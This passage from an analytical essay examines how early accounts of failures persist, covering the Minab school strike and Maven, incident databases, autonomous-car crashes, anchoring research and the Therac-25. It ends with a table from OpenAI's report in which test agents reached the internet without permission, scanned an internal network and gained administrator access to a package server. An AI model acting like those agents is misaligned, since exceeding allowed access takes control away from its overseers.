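Headlines then erred in the opposite direction. Erfan (2026) summarised the same investigation under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although the Pentagon had published nothing and so had not publicly blamed anyone. The article lists overreliance on AI as the third of three failures, after outdated intelligence and the near-abolition of the unit that works to prevent civilian harm, which had shrunk from ten people to one at Central Command. Erfan adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

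According to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished review had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI contributed to the attack. If this is right, the statement that AI had nothing to do with the targeting was as premature as the claim that AI had caused the error. Language models may still have played no part, since Maven contains much besides Claude. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up lists of targets, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

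No public evidence shows that Claude, or any other system, chose the school without human involvement. There is better evidence that Maven recommended the site. That claim rests on unnamed sources, but they took part in the review and their account fits what the software does. It is much harder to say whether the recommendation made a difference. The building had been in the target database for years, and officers might have struck it anyway. But if they had had hours instead of minutes to prepare the list, one of them might have looked at a recent photograph. Defense One (2026) similarly argued in March that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could check it.

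The companies and officials involved describe the software in ways that suit them. Palantir told Bloomberg it was not responsible for the underlying data, and that nothing showed that its software was at fault. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself and cannot correct the databases it draws on. Yet after the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, including some that help it flag inconsistent intelligence. The changes don't prove that a weakness in Maven caused the strike, but they suggest that engineers thought better software could have helped.

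The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. In an exchange posted by Rupar (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that an investigation was ongoing and that the report would come out "when it's time".

### A smaller error that lasted

A minor detail of the Minab story is easier to trace than the AI claim. Early reports called the school a girls' school, but it taught both boys and girls, according to NBC News and Amnesty International, both cited in The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*. In early April, Minab's prosecutor said 120 pupils had died, 73 of them boys. On 19 May, Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) still described it as an "all-girls elementary school".

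Bloomberg's reporters may never have seen the prosecutor's figures, so this is evidence that the label was repeated, not that anyone refused to give up a belief. No government or company had an interest in keeping the label. It seems to have lasted because it was short, vivid and already in news outlets' earlier stories, and because there was no single announcement that would have led editors to drop it.

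### Two database entries

Researchers and officials use incident databases to look for patterns, so an error in one can affect conclusions about AI in general. The OECD and the AI Incident Database recorded Minab very differently.

| | OECD monitor, 19 March 2026 | AI Incident Database, 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An AI system "caused a fatal targeting error" | School "may have been mistaken for a military site" |
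| AI's role | Direct cause, "reportedly Claude" | Maven, reportedly with Claude, "used in the campaign's targeting workflow" |
| Author of the summary | AI | Daniel Atherton is the named editor |
| Classification | Hazard, with "no direct harm" | Incident, with AI as the main cause |
| Articles listed | Six | Two |

The summary in OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* uses "reportedly" only for which AI system was involved, and presents the claim that AI caused the error without qualification. A line above the summary warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. This protects the organisation but doesn't identify which part of the summary is doubtful.

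The claim seems to have entered through one article. Of the six listed, five are about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or similar topics. The monitor describes only the sixth, by Belli and Nemitz in the Italian newspaper TPI, as reporting a fatal targeting error involving Claude. That article appeared on 18 March, a week after officials had called an AI cause unlikely. The software then made the claim the title of the entry. It also classified the event as only a hazard, and explained this in the same words it used for an article about Anthropic's court case. The page therefore contained both the claim that AI had killed at least 165 people and the claim that no harm had occurred.

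*Incident 1492*, the AI Incident Database entry, is worded far more carefully, with "purportedly" and "reportedly" in its title. One of its two sources is Baker's article, which argues against blaming AI. But the page also has machine-assigned labels that list AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Anyone who counted incidents by those labels would include Minab among the failures caused by AI without seeing the editor's hedges.

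The databases also handle changes differently. The AI Incident Database has human editors, lets readers submit further reports or responses, and links each entry to its revision history, so readers can see when the wording changed. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news automatically. Its March page showed the dates of the articles but no revision history. Neither page includes a commitment to revisit the entry when an investigation ends. In late August, the AI Incident Database's description still mentioned "possible reliance on outdated target data" and left out the analyst's warning.

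In June the monitor created a second entry, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026). Its summary uses the milder phrase "reportedly involved" for Claude, and the explanation of its label includes a caveat that it is uncertain how the military had used the model. This is an improvement, but a reader who finds the March entry first has no way of knowing that the second exists. Someone counting entries could also mistake the two for separate events.

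### Whom people blame

News articles and databases show what people could have read, but experiments are better evidence of what they conclude. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read about cases in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less.

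If Bloomberg's account is right, Minab resembles the second situation, because Maven recommended the site and people failed to check it. The experiment would then predict that people blame the software too little, whereas Albergotti described a rush to blame AI. Both could be right. Participants in the experiment knew exactly who had erred, but in early March nobody outside the military did, and a new and controversial technology was easy to blame. People may also judge a car accident differently from an air strike, especially if they already have strong views about the war.

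People also tend to judge one AI system by the failures of another. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied failures in government services such as the handling of benefits. After reading that an algorithm had made a mistake, participants expected other algorithms to fail too. They generalised less from a mistake by a human official. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

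Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found something similar in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, after a single agent behaved immorally, participants thought worse of its whole group, whether the agent was an AI or a human. In the second, which gave the agent more individual character, they thought worse of the group only when the agent was an AI.

A false first account could therefore harm the reputation of systems uninvolved in the incident. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a chatbot chose a target, readers may trust a hospital's scheduling assistant less. That distrust might outlast a correction, as the low opinion of the vendor did in the hospital example, though these experiments did not test corrections. A false account that clears an AI system could instead leave people too trusting.

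### Chatbots that repeat old claims

Language models learn from both first accounts and corrections, and there may be more of the first accounts. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. They asked it to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a concern, and most of the papers received high marks. The researchers also asked the model about 61 claims taken from such papers, and about two-thirds of its answers were positive.

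The test is limited evidence about AI incidents. The first task asked for a judgment of the paper's quality, not its history, although a careful reviewer would mention a retraction. GPT-4o mini was also a small model from 2024. Today's models are much more capable and often search the web before they answer, so they can find recent corrections. But a search can also turn up the old story, and a model that reads the OECD's March entry on Minab without its disclaimer would have a respectable source for a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

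Models can make new errors about an incident as well as repeat old ones. The AI Incident Database lists a separate case in which Gemini and Grok, the chatbots of Google and xAI, reportedly mistook a genuine photograph of the Minab graves for one of an unrelated disaster. The true account was already available, and the chatbots reportedly told people not to believe it.

The OECD's March entry is a closer example of AI repeating a first account, because an AI system wrote the summary. The system took the strongest claim in a mixed group of articles and restated it as fact. One entry is little evidence of how often this happens. A fair test would ask several current models, with and without web search, about incidents whose explanations changed on known dates, and check whether their answers gave the old cause, the new one or both. It would also need questions that don't mention the correction,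 since someone who asks a chatbot what happened at Minab may not know that the explanation has changed.

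## How first accounts shape police, regulators and courts

Police officers, regulators and prosecutors sometimes have to act when only the first account of an accident is available. The best-documented examples involve cars that drive themselves or help a driver to steer and brake, because US federal investigators study some of these crashes for a year or more and publish their findings. Enough time has passed since four cases from 2017 to 2023 to compare the first claim in each with later evidence and with the decisions officials made in between. Three of the first accounts were more favorable to the technology or its maker than the evidence justified, and one wrongly suggested that a car had been driving itself.

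### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", automated or human. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that she had watched video from the car and repeated the driver's account that the collision happened "like a flash". She then told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable". Her department was more careful, emphasising in a statement on 20 March that it had not yet determined fault (quoted in TribLIVE's *Self-driving Uber likely not at fault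 in deadly Tempe crash*).

Moir's explanation was premature because her officers did not test how far ahead a driver could have seen Herzberg until 22 March. That night an officer in dark clothes stood near the crash site with a bicycle while another drove the Uber car towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the car's sensors first detected her. The driver in the test knew where to look and was travelling at 5 mph, so the result overstates how far an ordinary driver could have seen, but the difference between the two distances is large.

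On 24 May the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its *Preliminary Report* (2018). The car's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking in automated mode to reduce erratic behaviour, and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Moir was partly right, as the NTSB also noted that Herzberg wore dark clothing and crossed where the street lights did not shine directly on the road.

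Moir's detectives contradicted her in June, calling the crash "entirely avoidable". According to Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice*, they calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down 204 times, and Hulu confirmed that a television show had been streaming on her account until about the moment of the crash. The detectives sought a manslaughter charge against Vasquez.

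The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and had switched off Volvo's own collision-avoidance system during automated driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that investigators also found Uber's software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

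Some dispute the NTSB's ranking of these causes. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that anyone would lose vigilance after completing the same uneventful route 72 times, and that safety agencies blame drivers too readily. Vasquez's lawyer made a similar argument in court.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash took place, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney announced in a one-page letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She also wrote that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

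Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a second phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber had left the business by then, after announcing in 2020 that it was selling its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up.

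### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise later said the taxi pulled forward because its software had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one.

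In its first statement to the press, Cruise said that the taxi had braked hard to reduce the impact, but left out the dragging. It also left the dragging out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The first, filed on 3 October, described the crash only up to the taxi's first stop. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise had earlier that day given the agency a video that covered what happened after the crash. The second was the ten-day report. Cruise disclosed the dragging in an update the following month.

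The first account was therefore true but incomplete, and the regulator received a misleading summary along with the evidence that showed it was misleading. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that NHTSA later said it had discovered the omission by viewing the video it had requested from Cruise.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise initially showed its officials ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise insisted it had shown them the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide.

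GM and Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what had gone wrong, and its 195-page report came out in January 2024. In several meetings, Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had played a video of the crash instead of describing it, and the video had not played properly (CarExpert, *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*). Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the full 45 seconds but "internet connectivity issues" cut it short (Electrek, *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident*, 2024). The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, 2024), but they found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024).

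Cruise called these "third-party findings", although it had helped choose and pay the third party. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out GM's entirely. Few people seem to have judged the report for themselves. The programmer Luu compared five news stories with the report and thought the reporters on four of them had probably not read it.

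The finding about intent soon looked doubtful. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that the company cooperate. The finding and the admission may not conflict outright, since the lawyers judged the overall conduct of Cruise's leaders and the admission concerned one document. But anyone who had read only January's headlines would have been misled.

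The other penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Under the consent order of September 2024, it paid NHTSA $1.5 million while maintaining that it had reviewed the incident reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt it far more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

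### The 40% figure for Tesla's Autosteer

A first account can also be a number. In May 2016 a driver died in Florida while using Tesla's Autopilot, a system that controls a car's speed and steering under the driver's supervision. NHTSA closed its investigation on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, the agency stated that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by "almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The rate, which counted only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, had gone from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

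NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage behind these rates. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. The agency then refused the request, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After the court ruled against NHTSA, government lawyers handed over the data in November 2018, 677 days after the agency published its claim. The firm released its analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019.

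The main problem was that Tesla had supplied the exact mileage at Autosteer installation for only 13% of the cars. The agency needed that figure to work out how far each car had gone before and after installation, so that it could compare crash rates.

| Mileage data | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
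| Readings before and after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| First reading comes after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading, so assumed to have Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The totals reproduce the agency's result. Dividing 86 crashes by 64.8 million miles gives 1.33 per million, and dividing 192 by 235.9 million gives 0.81, a fall of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no earlier miles. Those cars must have been driven before they crashed, so leaving out their miles made driving without Autosteer look more dangerous than it was.

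For the cars with a gap between mileage readings, the missing miles add up to about 59 million, 2.6 times as many as the agency had counted as driven before installation, so the result depends heavily on when they were driven. The crash rate in this group rose by about 60% after Autosteer was installed if drivers covered all those miles beforehand, but fell by more than 75% if they covered them all afterwards. The actual change lies somewhere in that range, and the data cannot narrow it further.

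In the one group with complete data, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The recheck showed that the agency had no sound basis for its figure, whatever Autosteer's actual effect. Quality Control Systems did not conclude that Autosteer causes crashes. It could not vouch for Tesla's data, and it noticed that cars with more miles seemed less likely to crash, which suggests that something was wrong even with the group with complete data. Many of the cars also had emergency braking before they had Autosteer, so a real fall in crashes might have had another cause.

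On the day NHTSA published the figure, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted it on Twitter and Bloomberg ran the headline "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". Tesla cited it again fourteen months later, in March 2018, after another driver using Autopilot died, in Mountain View, California. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory", but it did not withdraw the figure.

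These uses came before both NHTSA's caveat and the outside analysis, so they show that the figure lasted but not that anyone kept using it after a correction. In October 2018, Tesla started publishing its own quarterly crash statistics. It then had newer numbers to quote, which gave it a reason to drop the old figure whether or not it accepted the criticism.

The underlying question remains open. NHTSA began a new investigation of Autopilot in 2021 and expanded it in 2022 to examine whether the system "may exacerbate human factors or behavioral safety risks" by weakening drivers' supervision. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings for inattentive drivers. Missing data also remain a problem. Senator Markey's office has complained that a crash severe enough to destroy a Tesla's communications equipment may never appear in the company's statistics.

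### Spring, Texas, 2021

The first official account of a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, a suburb of Houston, made the car seem more at fault than it was. On 17 April 2021 the car left a residential road, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. The local constable, Mark Herman, said his investigators were "100 percent certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat. They had found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back.

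Herman had not said that Autopilot was driving. In Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021), the Associated Press noted that it was unclear whether the driver-assist system had been on. But a moving car with nobody at the wheel leaves few other explanations, so readers could easily infer that Autopilot was driving. The position of the bodies was better evidence of where the men had died than of where they had been sitting when the car hit the tree, because the fire had burned for hours before anyone could look.

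Tesla disputed the account nine days after the crash, telling investors on a call that someone had probably been in the driver's seat (ABC13, 2021). Tesla was right, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders had no strong reason at that point to believe the company over the police.

In its preliminary report of 10 May, the NTSB described home security video of the owner getting into the driver's seat. Its investigators had also taken a similar car to the same road and could not get Autosteer to engage. The agency still warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause (NTSB, 2021). In October, after examining the deformed steering wheel and the car's data recorder, it announced that someone had been in the driver's seat and that the car had reached 67 mph.

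The NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, appeared in February 2023, nearly 22 months after the crash. The driver had apparently survived the impact and moved to the back seat. The report gave the probable cause as speeding by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. Fortune (2023) reported that Autopilot could not have been in use because the road had no lane markings. Cruise control alone might have worked there, but only up to 30 mph.

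Some local coverage still carries the constable's account. KHOU's *Two dead in wreck involving Tesla* (2021) has two updates at the top, the first of which mentions the video of the owner. Below them, the original story quotes the "100 percent certain" claim in full, and the line under the headline still says that investigators are confident the seat was empty. The station did not add the NTSB's findings of October 2021 or February 2023, which disproved the claim.

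Investigators can sometimes answer such questions much faster. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, in the same county as Spring, and killed someone inside. This car did not burn, and its data survived. Within four weeks the NTSB reported that the driver had switched on Tesla's driver-assistance system but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) presents these findings as preliminary and does not yet name a probable cause.

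### Experiments on judges and investigators

Psychologists have tested whether early information sways legal professionals, mostly through experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how much they would award a man who could no longer walk after being hit by a truck with faulty brakes. Some judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because the damages might not exceed $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request clearly had no merit given his injuries, but the judges who considered it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for those who had not.

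In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German judges and prosecutors the file of a rape case. Each then imagined a phone call from a journalist, who asked whether the sentence would be above or below a certain figure. The average sentence was about 33 months when the figure was three years, and about 25 months when it was one year. In another experiment, legal professionals rolled loaded dice to produce a prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. Those who rolled a high number gave sentences of about eight months, compared with five months for those who rolled a low one. More experienced participants were no less susceptible.

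Research on police hypotheses is closer to the cases above, because those cases involve early explanations rather than numbers. In *Prime Suspect* (2009), O'Brien gave volunteers a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect halfway through. Those who did remembered more of the evidence against that person and read ambiguous evidence as pointing to them. The volunteers were not police officers, but in *The 'Elasticity' of Criminal Evidence* (2008), Ask, Rebelius and Granhag found a related bias among Swedish police trainees. The trainees thought evidence was less reliable when it contradicted the main hypothesis about a murder than when it supported it. The difference was large for a witness statement and much smaller for a DNA test.

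That last result may help explain why Moir's opinion did not hinder her detectives. A Hulu log is much less open to interpretation than dark video or a driver's memory. The constable's investigators in Spring, by contrast, had to rely on the position of two bodies after a long fire.

These experiments show that early information can affect professional judgment, but not how often it does in practice. The participants read short files alone and answered within minutes, whereas the detectives in Tempe had three months, federal colleagues and a critical press. The detectives could also collect new evidence, which the participants could not. But a detective may have to work for the chief whose theory he is testing, a pressure no participant faced.

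### Whether the first accounts changed any decision

To tell whether an early account shaped an official decision, we can ask first whether the decision fits that account, and then whether officials might have made the same decision without it.

| Decision | Fits the first account? | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber's testing, March 2018 | No | The crash video, press reports of trouble in Uber's programme |
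| Tempe police seek to charge the driver, June 2018 | No | Phone records, film from inside the car |
| Yavapai County declines to charge Uber, March 2019 | Yes | The difficulty of convicting a company, evidence not yet public |
| NHTSA opens no new Autopilot defect inquiry until 2021 | Yes | Few known crashes at first, other priorities |
| California leaves Cruise's permits in place until 24 October 2023 | Yes | The time that any inquiry takes |
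| Federal agencies investigate the Spring crash, April 2021 | Yes | Two deaths and a severe battery fire |

In Tempe, the first two decisions went against Moir. Governor Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber to Arizona, suspended its testing eight days after the crash. He called the crash video "disturbing and alarming" in a letter quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* (2018). Moir had used video to argue that the crash was hard to avoid.

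Her remarks may even have made the police more careful. Bill Richardson, a retired officer from a nearby city, warned in a newspaper column that they could lead to "command bias", in which a chief's opinion steers an investigation towards a particular result. After the detectives disagreed with her, he suggested that the extra scrutiny had helped. Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash* reports that the president of the Tempe officers' association replied that the police had always intended to do a thorough job. Either could be right, but neither view supports the idea that she swayed the investigation.

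The decision not to charge Uber is the only one in the case that matches what Moir said about the company, but it is weak evidence that she influenced it. Polk, who made the decision, worked in another county and decided almost a year later, after reading the detectives' report. Polk also distrusted the collision video, on which Moir had mainly based her opinion. A prosecutor would have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and connect it to the people who ran Uber's programme, which is much harder than showing that one driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months after Polk's decision.

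Political interest is another possible explanation. Arizona had courted the industry, and Maricopa's prosecutors had worked with Uber. Maricopa handed the case to Yavapai County to deal with that conflict, but Polk did not give her reasons, so nobody can check whether the transfer worked. Richardson suspected that Moir's statement was also political. If so, politics could have caused both the statement and the later decision, without the statement influencing the decision.

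Some decisions on the night of the crash are more worrying because nobody could reverse them. An officer told Vasquez during a sobriety test that she was unlikely to face charges. A specialist officer saw no grounds for taking a blood sample, and Uber's supervisor didn't ask for the drug test that company policy required. The NTSB later ruled out impairment as a factor, so the missing sample probably did not matter. Moir had not yet made her statement, so it can't be the reason the sample wasn't taken. But if officers already thought the crash was nobody's fault, they had less reason to collect evidence of fault.

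The argument for influence is stronger in the Autosteer case, though far from conclusive. Quality Control Systems argued that the delay in releasing the data had turned a weak claim into "an established Agency policy to tolerate crashes involving Autopilot". The 40% figure can't explain why NHTSA closed its first inquiry, because both appeared in the same report, but it might help explain why the agency waited more than four years to open another. The long fight over the data doesn't necessarily mean that officials were protecting the figure. According to ISHN's *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*, NHTSA had a habit of resisting such requests, and none of the lawsuits the article covers ended in a judgment in the agency's favour.

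Cruise provides the best evidence that a first account changed what officials did. California's regulators let its driverless taxis keep running for three weeks and suspended them after learning about the dragging. They would probably have acted sooner if Cruise had described it clearly on 3 October. Missing information is enough to explain the delay without any bias by the regulators, because Cruise knew about the dragging and did not make sure they understood it. Cruise is therefore a poor example of the continued influence effect, since the regulators changed their minds once they had the evidence.

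In Spring, Texas, the constable's claim that the driver's seat was empty drew national attention to a crash that might otherwise have looked like ordinary speeding. The claim may have helped prompt the NTSB investigation that disproved it, though the agency had other reasons for looking into the crash, since it was already studying fires in electric cars.

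## How an early diagnosis steers developers

The engineers who run a failed system usually have to repair it long before an agency like the NTSB could finish an investigation. They base the repair on what they think caused the failure, so a wrong or partial diagnosis can leave the real fault in place.

### From a plausible cause to a closed case

Suppose the hospital's engineers, like its spokesman, blame the vendor's update. They remove it on Monday, and for the next ten days the assistant cancels no appointments, so they close the case without looking at the settings. A month later, a dozen more appointments disappear. Because everyone thinks the assistant is working again, a manager assumes a clerk made a mistake and sees no reason to tell the engineers.

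The weakest step is the ten quiet days. Say the fault strikes at random, once every 20 days on average. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of ten days without a failure is e^(−10/20), or about 61%. If the engineers gave the repair a 50% chance of being right, and the right repair would certainly stop the cancellations, Bayes' rule gives their new level of confidence:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 0.62

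Developers have learned very little, and would need about 60 days without an incident to reach 95% confidence. Removing an update also usually involves a restart, which can clear an unrelated fault for a while and make the repair look better than it was.

### Triage notes and blood clots

Hospital records offer large-scale evidence that an early label narrows the search, the first part of this sequence. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with congestive heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs.

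Before the doctor arrives, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases and gave only the symptom in the rest. The researchers compared patients seen by the same doctor and adjusted for age, the severity of the heart failure and several risk factors for clots.

| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tests for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
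| Average wait for that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor orders a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Doctor finds a clot during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosis within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row shows that patients whose notes mentioned heart failure turned out to have clots about as often as the others, which suggests that the doctors were not simply responding to a lower risk. Given the margin of error, the risk could have been about a fifth lower, but doctors tested these patients a third less often.

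However, nurses did not mention heart failure at random. A patient who told the nurse about heart trouble probably told the doctor too, so the doctor may have anchored on the patient's account and not on the note. Ly and colleagues also think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other factors. Even when the note gave only the symptom, doctors found about one in five of the eventually diagnosed clots during the visit.

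These doctors had one advantage over software engineers. A software fault can disappear for months, but the researchers assumed that a clot keeps causing breathlessness until somebody finds it.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a 1980s cancer-treatment machine run by conventional software, not AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

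The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made from a much stronger electron beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could reach the patient directly.

In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, kept stopping with an error message and indicating that it had delivered no dose. Each time, the operator resumed the treatment. The machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal single treatment.

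AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, and found that a brief switch fault could give the computer a wrong reading. AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not be sure of the cause. But it redesigned how the machine sensed the turntable's position, and claimed that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

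The problem with that claim is clear without hindsight. AECL's calculation could show that switch faults had become less dangerous, but that would make overdoses less likely only if switch faults were causing them.

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin after treatment on a machine that already had the new design. AECL told the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the reddening, and listed technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. The following March a man in Tyler, Texas, felt what seemed like an electric shock during treatment. AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and suggested that he might have had an actual electric shock. An engineering firm found no electrical problem, the hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later it overdosed another patient.

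The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then retraced what she had done until they could reproduce the error at will. She had mistyped the kind of treatment and quickly corrected it. The software could miss a correction made within about eight seconds, so part of the machine was set for one treatment and part for the other.

The last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, revealed a second bug. A counter returned to zero every 256th time it advanced, and at zero the software skipped a check on the turntable. This could cause an overdose only if the operator pressed a particular key at that moment. Neither bug required a faulty switch, and both were triggered so rarely that a machine could treat patients for months without an accident, whatever AECL had repaired.

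Leveson and Turner criticise AECL for settling on the switch as the cause without adequate evidence. They are also wary of treating the two bugs as the full explanation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, shared some of the faulty software, but it had mechanical and electrical safeguards that prevented overdoses. AECL had left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. An engineer who fixed only the two bugs would have left the machine vulnerable to others.

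### OpenAI's repairs in July 2026

OpenAI also repaired a fault shortly before a worse failure, so it is tempting to tell the story of the Hugging Face attack in the same way. The public evidence supports only part of that story. This is what staff saw and did before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No action described |
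| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands on the package server | Took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials |
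| 5–6 July | The flaw that had given agents administrator access | Built a new server, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker |
| 7 July | No warning described | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

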